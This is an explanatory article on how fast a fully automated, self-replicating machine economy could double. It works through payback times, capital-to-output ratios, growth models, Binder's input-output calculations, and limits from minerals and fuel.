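# How fast a self-replicating machine economy could double

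## What a doubling time measures

A self-replicating machine economy is a stock of factories, robots, mines and power plants that can build more of everything it consists of, without human workers. No such economy exists, but economists and engineers study the idea because the stock would grow like savings at compound interest, and because its pace would depend on things people can measure now, such as the energy needed to make a solar panel or the time it takes to build a factory. The pace is usually given as a doubling time, the time a stock growing at a steady rate takes to become twice as large. Published figures range from days to several years. The mathematician John von Neumann developed both a model of an economy in which goods produce goods and a design for a machine that builds copies of itself.

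Machines already make machines; lathes, for example, cut parts for other lathes. But growth stays slow because a second lathe is of little use without a second machinist, and buying lathes does not produce machinists. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, traces this constraint to the late nineteenth century. Until then, more output had led to more people, who produced more output. That feedback loop ended when people began to have fewer children as output rose. If machines could do the machinists' work, a new loop would form without needing more people, because more capital would yield more output, which the owners could turn into more capital.

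Nearly every estimate of the doubling time therefore assumes full automation, meaning that machines perform every task in production. If machines can do everything except inspect new power plants, and the number of human inspectors is fixed, factories and robots can multiply for a while but soon run short of electricity. From then on, the whole economy can grow only as fast as the inspectors can approve new plants. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to such "weak links". Economists who take them seriously have forecast output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which contains the most detailed recent calculations, answers that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full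 automation will not happen. That seems a fair way to divide the question. A doubling time calculated under full automation is an estimate of how fast the economy would grow if machines performed every task, and it can't be used to predict whether or when they will.

In a fully automated economy, robots and the computers that direct them supply the labour. They are physical capital too, so the capital stock has to reproduce them along with its steel mills.

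### Growth rates, and how fast things double now

Write g for the growth rate, the continuous rate of increase per year. A stock that starts at size K₀ has size K₀ × e^(gt) after t years, and it has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so

doubling time = 0.693 / g.

Official statistics usually give the percentage rise over a year instead. If the stock rises by a fraction r in a year, then g = ln(1 + r). When r is 3%, r and g are almost the same, but a stock that doubles once a year has r = 1 (100%) and g = 0.693.

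World output currently doubles about every 23 years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). To calculate that figure, the IMF weights countries by what their money buys at home. At market exchange rates, which give poorer and faster-growing countries less weight, the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put 2026 growth at 2.6%, which gives a doubling time of 27 years.

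The number of industrial robots doubles faster. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gives six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. Newer counts from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, imply a slightly slower doubling time of 6.8 years. The stock grew from 2,439,543 in 2018 (IFR, *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots*, 2019) to 5 million in 2025 (IFR, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Growth slowed over that period. The stock rose by 15% in 2018, which would double it in five years, but by only 9% in 2025, which would take eight. These figures reflect how many robots factories chose to buy from manufacturers that rely on human workers, so they don't measure how fast robots could build robots.

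| Rise over one year | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 0.031 | 23 years | World output, 2026 |
| 9% | 0.086 | 8 years | Industrial robots, 2025 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold for "explosive" growth |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | |
| 172% | 1.0 | 8.3 months | |
| 409,500% | 8.3 | 1 month | |

The last row shows why people who discuss fast growth stop using annual percentages.

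All such conversions assume that the growth rate stays constant, which in a machine economy means that the technology does not change. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves. A published doubling time is therefore best read as the pace at one level of technology, and the next doubling may well be quicker.

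### Payback time and replication time

Many estimates start from a payback time, the time a piece of capital needs to produce as much as went into making it. Both can be measured in money, energy or mass. In Binder's example, a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days.

Imagine a field of these panels whose owner puts all their energy into making more panels. Each day the field yields enough energy to add a tenth of itself. If new panels start work at once, the field K grows according to

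dK/dt = K / T,

where T is the payback time. The solution is K₀ × e^(t/T), so the growth rate is 1/T, and the doubling time is 0.693 T, or just under seven days. At first sight it looks wrong that the field doubles before a single panel has paid for itself. But the panels added on the first day are already producing on the second, and their output goes into further panels. It is interest on interest.

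This is the best case. Panels wear out, some of the energy goes to other uses, construction takes time, and panels need glass and copper as well as energy. Every one of these slows the field down and none speeds it up, so a payback time sets a ceiling on growth:

g ≤ 1/T, and doubling time ≥ 0.693 T.

Replication time is a different quantity. It is the time one complete self-replicating system takes to finish one copy of itself. Picture a factory that spends a year building a second factory, which does no work until the last bolt is in. After a year there are two, and after two years four. This system doubles every T, and its growth rate is 0.693/T. With T set to one year, the two cases come apart quickly:

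| | Payback time of 1 year, output at work immediately | One finished copy after 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 1.0 per year | 0.69 per year |
| Doubling time | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| Size after 1 year | 2.7 | 2 |
| Size after 5 years | 148 | 32 |
| Size after 10 years | 22,026 | 1,024 |

Real industry usually falls between the columns. If the factory delivers its output in quarterly batches, each adding a quarter to the existing stock and productive on arrival, the stock grows 2.44-fold in a year and doubles in a little over nine months. Growth can also be slower than in the right-hand column. If each finished factory needs a further year of commissioning before it can start copying itself, the number of factories goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 in successive years, and the doubling time settles at about 1.44 years.

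A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of equipment a year has a payback time of one year, but its doubling time could be eight months, twelve months or longer, depending on how soon the new equipment starts producing. Treating the payback time as the doubling time gives a figure 44% above the theoretical minimum. This error is small compared with the range of estimates, which runs from days to years, but it can make two estimates look further apart than they are.

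The ceiling can also be far above the actual rate. Binder calculated payback times for sectors of the US economy, assuming that robots and computers replace workers and that plants run nearly around the clock. A sector's payback time is how long it takes to produce the amount of its own product needed to reproduce it, including what its suppliers use. Oil and gas extraction has the longest under current technology, at about 40 days, which by itself would permit a doubling every 28 days. Yet the fastest rate at which all the sectors can grow together is 1.15 per year, a doubling in about seven months. An oil field needs pumps, pipes and buildings as well as oil, and a payback time measured in oil leaves out most of what goes into making them. A short payback time in one sector is therefore weak evidence of fast overall growth, though a long one in a sector that everything else depends on would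 be enough to rule it out.

### Which stock is doubling

"The economy doubles" can mean a doubling of the number of robots, the value of all physical capital, the electricity supply, the mass of machinery, or the monetary value of output. These can grow at very different rates while the mix of things in the economy is changing.

Suppose a small machine economy has $100 million of capital: $50 million of power plants, $47 million of factories and 100 robots worth $30,000 each. In one year it builds another 100 robots, expands its factories by 10% and adds 5% to its power plants. The number of robots has doubled, while total capital has grown by 10.2%, a rate that would double it in about seven years. Electricity capacity, growing at 5% a year, would take about fourteen years to double. If the price of a robot also halved that year, the robots' total value would not have changed.

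Price changes can also make growth look faster than it is. The IMF table from April shows world output rising from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to $126.3 trillion in 2026 in current dollars. At that rate the dollar figure would double in about ten years, but the volume of goods and services would take more than twice as long. Inflation and exchange rates account for the difference.

Once an economy settles into steady growth, every part of it grows at the same rate and one doubling time describes them all. Before that, the doubling time depends heavily on what is measured. Binder modelled how today's US economy would change over to maximum growth after full automation, and found that machinery and primary metals double within months while utilities, chiefly electricity, take years. Machinery has to grow quickly because it starts at only 1.1% of US output, against 17% in the fastest-growing mix.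 Robots grow even faster. In the version of the model where plants run nearly around the clock, their number goes from almost nothing to 20 million in about four years, while utilities grow fourfold. Growth this uneven cannot last, because robots can't run without power.

Davidson and Hadshar state their estimates in robots, a term they extend to other machines that do physical work. They add that the robots' doubling time will not at first match the speed of industrial expansion, because robots will be few compared with human workers. Binder prefers utilities as a single measure of the economy's size, because producing anything takes energy. His choice looks better for the early years. Doubling the electricity supply takes a great deal of construction, whereas a small number of robots can double at little expense and with little effect on the rest of the economy.

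### Steady rate, first doubling and technological limit

Even with the yardstick settled, people who ask how fast a machine economy could double may have any of three questions in mind.

One kind of doubling time describes the steady growth of a mature machine economy. It is how long the whole economy takes to double, using production methods that exist today, once machines do all the work and the mix of industries is the one that grows fastest. It does not depend on where the economy started. Most of the estimates near one year are of this kind. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Its longer calculation, which allows for costlier mining and for building delays, gives 1.2 years if plants stop only for maintenance and similar pauses, and nine months if they never stop. Both figures assume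 that the owners reinvest all output.

Another is the time to the first doubling from today's economy. It is longer, because existing industry mostly makes things other than machinery. Binder starts with a simple model. Investors put a fraction s of present output each year into a fully automatic sector, which also reinvests everything it makes and so grows at its own rate g. If one unit of yearly output requires k units of capital, the automatic sector matches the old economy, and total output has doubled, after

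t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s).

The logarithm makes the answer fairly insensitive to s. If 13% of US output is invested, about the share that now goes into structures, equipment and housing, the doubling takes about five years. If 0.1% is invested, it takes about twelve. A sector that starts at a thousandth of the economy's size needs only ten doublings to catch up.

His fuller model covers 71 industries and holds household consumption at its present level. In it, utilities first double in 2.4 to 4.3 years, depending mostly on how many hours a week the plants run. The second doubling takes another 1.4 to 1.9 years and the third 1.1 to 1.5, as the economy approaches its steady growth rate. In the cases he considers most plausible, construction delays and normal saving habits lengthen the first doubling to four or five years. All of these times are counted from full automation, not from the present.

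Readers easily confuse how fast the economy could grow from today's equipment with how fast it could grow with today's technology once the equipment suits the purpose. When one reader suggested that chip factories would hold growth back, Binder drew this distinction and argued that in the second case chips are too small a part of the capital stock to matter much. The reader was not persuaded, and thought that chips might still become the bottleneck after a few doublings.

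The remaining question is the technological limit, meaning how short the doubling time could become with the best methods that physics and engineering allow. Estimates of this limit give the shortest published figures. Binder designed a solar power system with thin, short-lived panels and found that it could double in ten days to a month, even with generous allowances for transport. This bound applies only to energy supply. He leaves open whether robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains, would make the rest of the economy double more slowly.

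Davidson and Hadshar answer two of these questions in a single paper. They estimate that robots might double in on the order of a year with current physical technology, and in days or weeks at the limit of what is feasible. The two figures are consistent because the faster doubling would come only after a long run of technical improvement.

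## Estimates from the ratio of capital to output

The simplest estimates of a doubling time compare the value of an economy's capital with the value of what it produces in a year. Suppose that machines do all the work, so that physical capital is the only input. Let K be the value of the capital and A the output that one dollar of capital yields in a year. If the owners reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, then

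dK/dt = sAK − dK,

and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − d.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, interprets A physically as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. A is also the inverse of the capital-to-output ratio, and so of the payback time T. If the owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out, the growth rate g equals A, which is again the ceiling 1/T.

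### Why the same ratio gives slow growth today

The formula holds for the present economy too. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses round figures for the United States, with capital worth 2.5 years of output (so A is 0.4), 20% of output invested and 5% depreciation. That gives growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If Americans invested all their output, the formula would give 35% a year and a doubling in two years.

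Such growth could not last, because investment produces machines, not workers. If capital earns a third of income, as is commonly assumed, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, so output per dollar of capital falls by 37%. If an economy permanently raised its investment from 20% to 40% of output, its capital would grow by 11% a year at first. But as capital rose from 2.5 to five years' worth of output, growth would fall back to 3%, the pace set by growth in the number of workers and their productivity.

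If robots can do the workers' jobs, doubling the capital also doubles the workforce, so A stays constant instead of falling. Full automation does not change the formula itself.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate from factories

Davidson and Hadshar apply this reasoning to US manufacturing because factories are what would have to copy themselves. In 2022 manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Value added is an industry's sales minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from other industries, and it consists of pay, profits before depreciation, and taxes on production. (The paper mistakenly gives these figures in billions and inverts the ratio in its summary table, but the reasoning in its text uses the correct ratio.)

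Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a payback time of 2.1 years, which Davidson and Hadshar take as a doubling time of about two years. If new capital starts producing at once, its output compounds and the doubling time falls to 1.4 years. Depreciation lengthens the doubling time, but they do not subtract it. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives typical rates of 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures. At a rate of about 13%, depreciation offsets the effect of compounding, and the doubling time is again two years. The share that the owners reinvest affects the doubling time more than either compounding or depreciation does.

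| Share reinvested | Depreciation per year | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 5% | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| 100% | 10% | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 5% | 0.19 | 3.6 years |
| 20% | 5% | 0.05 | 15 years |

Actual manufacturing grows far more slowly. Its output rose by a total of 5% between 2022 and 2025 after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry*. Davidson and Hadshar attribute the gap to the need for human operators and the small share of output that becomes new capital. Spending on new factory buildings supports their claim that this share is small. It was $124 billion in 2022, according to the Bureau's *Private fixed investment* series, which is less than 5% of the value that manufacturers added.

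They then adjust the two years up and down. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they make only a small correction for this because determined builders have been faster. The ratio also leaves out human labour, which accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect robots to be cheaper than people, and the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots. They also think that very capable AI systems directing the robots and plants could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

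The labour adjustment looks smaller than they suggest. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* puts manufacturing pay at $1.02 trillion in 2022, or 39% of value added before counting employers' pension and insurance contributions, so "very roughly half" is about right. But the $2.6 trillion already includes those wages, and the owners of automated factories would not have to pay them, so they could reinvest the whole sum. The adjustment should instead add the cost of the robots to the $5.4 trillion of capital. Binder assumes that 15 cents' worth of robots and data centres can replace a dollar of yearly wages. At that price, replacing the entire manufacturing payroll would add about $150 billion, or 3%, to the capital. If robots and computers cost ten times as much, they would add 28%, and the payback time would lengthen in proportion.

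The gain from running equipment non-stop depends on how many hours it runs now. In Binder's data, construction operates for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, mines for 46 and utilities for 140, so non-stop operation could quadruple a crane's yearly output but add only a fifth to a power plant's. But machines with moving parts would wear out sooner.

The factor of two to four for better management is the weakest part of the estimate, and the final figure depends heavily on it. Davidson and Hadshar base it on differences among workers and firms today: the best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average, and the best firms about three times as much. Multiplying these would give six, which they reduce because new factories are hard to build quickly. But much of this evidence concerns output per worker, and the formula needs output per dollar of capital. A machinist who works twice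 as fast gets twice as much out of a lathe, but better management does little to speed up a blast furnace.

### The ratio for the whole economy

All US fixed assets, including houses and highways, were worth $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets*. US output that year was about $29.2 trillion. Dividing assets by output gives a payback time of 3.1 years, a year longer than in manufacturing. If all output is reinvested and assets depreciate by 5% a year, the doubling time is 2.6 years.

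A machine economy would not need much of this capital. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, private fixed assets are worth $70.3 trillion, of which $35.9 trillion is non-residential and $34.4 trillion is housing. Private housing alone makes up 38% of all fixed assets, while equipment owned by private businesses, worth $9.3 trillion, makes up only a tenth. A machine economy would not need offices either. As Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, firms build office space and buy vehicles with driver cabs only because they employ people.

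Private non-residential capital is worth just 1.2 years of US output, but that output still includes housing rents and the services that governments provide with their own buildings and roads. Manufacturing is a better guide because its ratio at least compares an industry's output with the same industry's capital.

### What a ratio of dollars leaves out

Using the manufacturing ratio means counting $2.6 trillion of bread, medicines, petrol and aircraft as new factories. That is reasonable only if a dollar of capital would yield as much value in building machines as it now does in making those goods. Some of the value added is also profit on patents and brands, which depends on what customers will pay and has little to do with how much machinery a plant could produce.

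Price changes can alter the ratio even when the factories stay the same. The bureau's figure for all fixed assets rose from $68.2 trillion in 2020 to $86.4 trillion in 2022. At Jones and Tonetti's rates of investment and depreciation, new building would explain only $2 trillion or $3 trillion of that increase, and higher prices must explain most of the rest. Fast growth would shift prices more. If robots make machinery cheaper relative to other goods, a dollar of output will buy more capital, and the doubling time will be shorter than the present ratio implies. If a rush to build raises the price of machines and copper, the doubling time will be longer.

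Another problem is that value added excludes the goods a factory buys, and the factory can't make anything without them. Take a machine that sells for $100, of which manufacturers add $60 and their suppliers (mines, power plants, hauliers) add $40. At the manufacturing ratio, the $60 requires $125 of capital. If the suppliers need $4 of capital for each dollar of value they add, they need another $160, and the payback time for the machine is 2.85 years. If they need only $1.50, it is 1.85 years. So the estimate is right only if suppliers use about as much capital per dollar of value added as factories do. Binder's industry-by-industry calculation, which follows these purchases through the whole supply chain, still gives a doubling time of about a year.

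Finally, the ratio describes the average existing plant, but a growing economy has to pay for new ones. The bureau subtracts past wear from its capital figures, so a ten-year-old press may be on the books at half its replacement cost and still stamp as many panels as when it was new. Today's stock contains many such machines, but in an economy that doubles every year or two, most machines are new. If a new plant costs 1.5 times the average plant's book value per unit of output, the payback time rises from 2.1 to 3.1 years. However, new plants also use better methods and may well produce more per dollar.

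These errors run in both directions, and some may cancel. None looks large enough to turn two years into twenty, or into a month.

### Growth models

The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reached a similar figure by another route. In his model, output depends on labour, computers and all other capital, and computers become able to do any human job. He assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are available immediately. Once machine labour has taken over, the growth rate is

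g = (a + mc) / (1 − k − m).

Here a is general technical progress (1% a year), c is the rate at which computers get cheaper (0.35 a year, which halves their price every two years), m is the combined weight of labour and computers in production (0.27), and k is the weight of other capital (0.5). With these values the economy grows at a rate of 0.45 a year and doubles in 18 months, compared with 16 years before machines could replace workers. This is much slower than the monthly doubling Hanson has forecast elsewhere.

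The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is partly a coincidence, because Hanson's growth comes almost entirely from falling computer prices. If c is zero in his formula, g is 4.3%, the same as before machine intelligence. This is because his weights add up to 0.77 instead of 1, so doubling all the machines and workers raises output by only 71%. He assumed diminishing returns so that growth could settle at a steady rate instead of accelerating indefinitely. His results are also sensitive to the numbers he chose. Raising the weights by a fifth, while lowering general technical progress to match past growth, brings the doubling time below six months.

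Trammell and Korinek assume constant returns, so twice the inputs give twice the output. Today capital and labour are complements, so more machines are of limited use without more productive workers. If machines become close enough substitutes for workers, capital alone can drive growth, even with no further technical progress, and the one-sector formula applies. If A (output per unit of capital) also rises, growth accelerates. In their illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. They put no figure on A, so their analysis supports the form of the estimate, but its size has to come from measurements like the factory ratio.

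They also consider production that needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Growth from accumulation alone then fades, but the fading can be very slow. The weight of inputs that machines cannot multiply matters little for the first doubling of the capital stock but a great deal by the tenth. Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income. If land has a weight of 5%, ten doublings reduce output per dollar of capital by 29%. With Hanson's missing 23%, they would reduce it by 80%.

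### Tasks that resist automation

The objection that a few "weak links" would hold growth down draws on the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease". As Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply it, growth is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good people become at everything else. The effect's strength depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is 1 or above, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited, but if it is below 1, the scarcest tasks cap total output.

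Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share x of output, while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity. Let x be a third, roughly the share that goes to cognitive work. Output then rises by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would rise by half, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. In their simulation of AI as a continuation of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improved as fast as computers have, growth would approach 10% by 2040. Their history of automation is less solid than the theory, since it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research to determine which tasks machines took over in which year, a measurement they themselves call heroic.

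Nearer-term forecasts are lower still. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Aghion and Bunel (2024), who question some of his empirical choices, get 0.7 percentage points. Neither forecast estimates how fast a fully automated economy would grow. Jones and Tonetti agree with the optimists about that case. If machines eventually do every task, capital alone produces output in their model, and growth explodes.

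The disagreement is therefore about the last few tasks. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, shows that even incomplete automation could have large effects. If 10% of tasks remain for people and the elasticity is 0.5, output can rise 100-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula would give only a tenfold rise with the same numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu get a larger rise because they let all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, which then have ten times as much of both. Some such movement seems likely, although workers would need time to retrain.

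A 100-fold rise is between six and seven doublings and would take less than 18 years at 30% growth a year. After that, the remaining human tasks would again limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that bottlenecks could well prevent growth of 30% a year if people still did a quarter of tasks and the elasticity were about a third. Their formula then allows only an eightfold rise, or three doublings, so average growth would stay below 30% a year if automation took more than eight years. They also warn that assuming infinite productivity overstates the possible growth. If machines supplied only nine times the present input to each task, output could grow tenfold at most.

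They add that when tasks are strong complements, automating 1% of them each year produces slow growth for a long time and very fast growth near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. Slow growth in the early years is therefore poor evidence of how fast the economy will eventually grow.

It also matters which tasks are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring has much to do with making machines. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can produce capital goods without people, the capital stock can multiply even while consumer services still need human labour. In one special case, where capital has a weight of one third in the production of consumer goods, consumption grows a third as fast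 as the stock of machines. If people were harder to replace than that, consumption would grow even more slowly, and owners might see little reason to keep reinvesting in machines. But a human task required for every new power plant or factory, such as the inspections in the earlier example, would slow the growth of the machine stock itself.

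## The maximum growth rate computed from input-output tables

The factory ratio gives the right answer only if mines, power plants and other suppliers need about as much capital per dollar of value as factories do. Input-output tables replace that assumption with data on what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for aluminium, for example, shows how many dollars of ore, electricity and machining smelters use up per dollar of metal they sell. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that his 1945 projection of American steel needs in 1950 came within a couple of percentage points, and that military planners later used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. With both kinds of table, one can calculate how fast a set of industries could expand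 by making more of everything it uses.

### Von Neumann's model

Suppose that households consume nothing and there is no foreign trade. Whatever the industries make then has three possible uses: other industries use it up in production, it replaces worn-out capital, or it becomes new capital. Let x be the list of all industries' yearly outputs and ẋ the speed at which those outputs are rising. Then

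x = Ax + Dx + Bẋ.

A, D and B are matrices, with a row for each good and a column for each industry that uses it. (This A is not the output per dollar of capital in the previous section.) In the carmakers' column of the purchased-inputs matrix A, the steel entry is the dollars of steel they use up per dollar of cars. In the capital matrix B, their machinery entry is the dollars of machinery they must own for each dollar of cars they make in a year. In the depreciation matrix D, their machinery entry is the dollars of machinery they must replace each year per dollar of cars.

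If every industry grows at the same rate g, the mix of industries stays fixed. Call that mix v. Since ẋ is then g times x, the equation becomes

(I − A − D)v = gBv,

where I is the identity matrix. The left side is what remains of each good after the industries have covered their purchases and their wear. The right side is the new capital they need in order to grow at rate g. For tables of this kind, a standard theorem guarantees that only one growth rate goes with a mix in which every industry has a positive size, and no other mix can sustain a faster one. This is the maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate.

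A two-industry economy is small enough to solve by hand. Let it consist of machinery makers and builders with these needs:

| Needed per dollar of yearly output | Machinery makers | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| Machine parts used up each year | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Machines owned | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Buildings owned | $1.00 | $0.50 |

Machines lose a tenth of their value each year, and buildings last indefinitely. Writing m for the output of machinery and c for the output of construction, the two balances are

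m − 0.2m − 0.1c = (g + 0.1)(m + c)

c = g(m + 0.5c).

The only solution with positive outputs is g = 0.4, with m twice as large as c. The economy doubles every 1.7 years.

As a check, suppose the machinery makers produce $200 million a year and the builders produce $100 million. Of the machinery makers' output, $50 million is used as parts and $30 million replaces worn machines. The remaining $120 million adds 40% to a $300 million stock of machinery, and the builders' $100 million adds 40% to a $250 million stock of buildings.

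Other mixes of output give slower growth. If each industry produces $100 million, the stock of buildings can grow by 67% a year but the stock of machines by only 25%, so many of the new buildings stand empty. If machinery output is $400 million and construction output is $100 million, the stock of machines can grow by 52% a year but the stock of buildings by only 22%.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

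*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves the same equation for 398 American industries, using tables for 2017, the latest year available in such detail. Binder took capital and depreciation figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities that private industry depends on. That brought the capital stock to about $34 trillion.

Binder then replaced the workers by adding two industries, robot manufacturing and data centres. A $30,000 robot body working nearly around the clock does the work of about four people who each earn $70,000 a year, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages for manual work takes about 10 cents' worth of robot. No one mass-produces such robots yet, so Binder put together their list of inputs from existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Replacing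 any worker, manual or not, also takes computing power. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces 130 workers, so each dollar of yearly wages takes about 5 cents' worth of data centre. In the model, companies own their robots and rent their computing power.

The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours the machines run. Binder compared current operation with three alternatives. At full capacity, plants keep their current shifts but run every machine throughout them. In emergency use, plants are staffed around the clock, as in wartime, and machines stop only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. At the upper extreme, machines run 168 hours a week without pauses. Each row of the table adds one more burden to the row above it.

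| Growth rate (per year) | Current use | Full capacity | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With mining and fuel extraction needing twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 for structures | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
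| With part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before resource costs and delays, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at current use and in about 10.5 months at emergency use. The growth rate of 0.59 in the fourth row gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. Binder expects a robot economy to run between emergency use and 168 hours a week. He assumes machines wear out with age, however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency use and 0.09 at 168 hours.

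The cost of replacing workers makes little difference to the maximum growth rate because robots and data centres are a small part of what the economy has to build. In the fastest-growing mix, robots account for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction and machinery together account for 37%, compared with 6% today.

That conclusion depends on the assumed costs. When Binder assumed that robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the growth rate fell by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46 at emergency use (doubling in 1.5 years) and from 0.56 to 0.33 at current use (doubling in 2.1 years). Binder understates this effect in a later article for general readers, where he writes that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly.

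The computing requirement could plausibly be more than ten times Binder's central figure. That figure comes from Carlsmith (2020), who estimated that a quadrillion operations a second might match a human brain, with a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were 100 times the central figure, each dollar of wages would require $5 worth of data centre, and computing would become the main thing the economy had to reproduce. In an online discussion, Binder, who posts as djbinder, accepted that computing costs 1,000 times higher could greatly slow growth, but he didn't expect such costs to last long because the price of running AI models keeps falling.

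Results for other countries are similar. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits that inflate output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. In the other 16, the growth rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average is 0.54, the same as for the United States in these tables. He found no reliable figures for China but told a reader he would expect a somewhat higher rate there, because its economy relies more on labour.

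### Minerals and fuel

The tables describe mines that work today's deposits, but a growing economy would have to mine poorer ones. Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore grade, because getting the same metal from ore of half the grade requires mining twice as much rock.

Copper is the bulk metal most affected. By his account nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining that much again, about 800 million tonnes. The grade of new ore would fall from about 0.5% to 0.37%, and the capital needed per tonne would rise 1.4-fold. At ten times today's capital stock, the grade would be near 0.15% and the capital needed per tonne would be 3.3 times today's level. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary silicate rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much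 energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors and transformers would be somewhat bulkier. Iron, which the machine economy needs most, is plentiful. Even with ten times today's capital stock, iron mines would need only 1.4 times as much capital per tonne.

Binder estimates that mineral depletion lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings, and he considers this an overestimate because manufacturers would switch materials. One reader was less sure about gold and silver. He calculated that extracting them from common rock at today's rate of production would cost more than the entire economy produces. He also noted that electronics depends on gold, though users would economise as prices rose. The mineral estimates only cover growth to ten times the economy's current size, which would take a little over three years at one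 doubling a year.

Oil is a harder limit. The world has burned about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock as large as the present one would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel used for everything else in the meantime. Expanding the stock fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, though burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. When a reader objected that industrial plants can already turn gas and coal into liquid fuel, Binder agreed that there are plenty of substitutes and said the limit applied only to today's production methods.

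An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar and nuclear power need more capital per unit of energy. Binder rebuilt the energy supply in his model with cost projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, assuming that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. At emergency use and before delays, the growth rates compare with 0.79 for fossil fuels as follows:

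| Sole source of power | Nuclear | Wind | Solar without storage | Solar with four hours of batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 2023 costs | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| At 2030 costs | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| At 2035 costs | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The figures for solar and wind are too favorable because they leave out backup and extra transmission lines. A reader also objected that four hours of batteries is far too little for a reliable supply from solar panels, and Binder agreed. But a real grid would combine several sources and need less storage than one running on solar alone.

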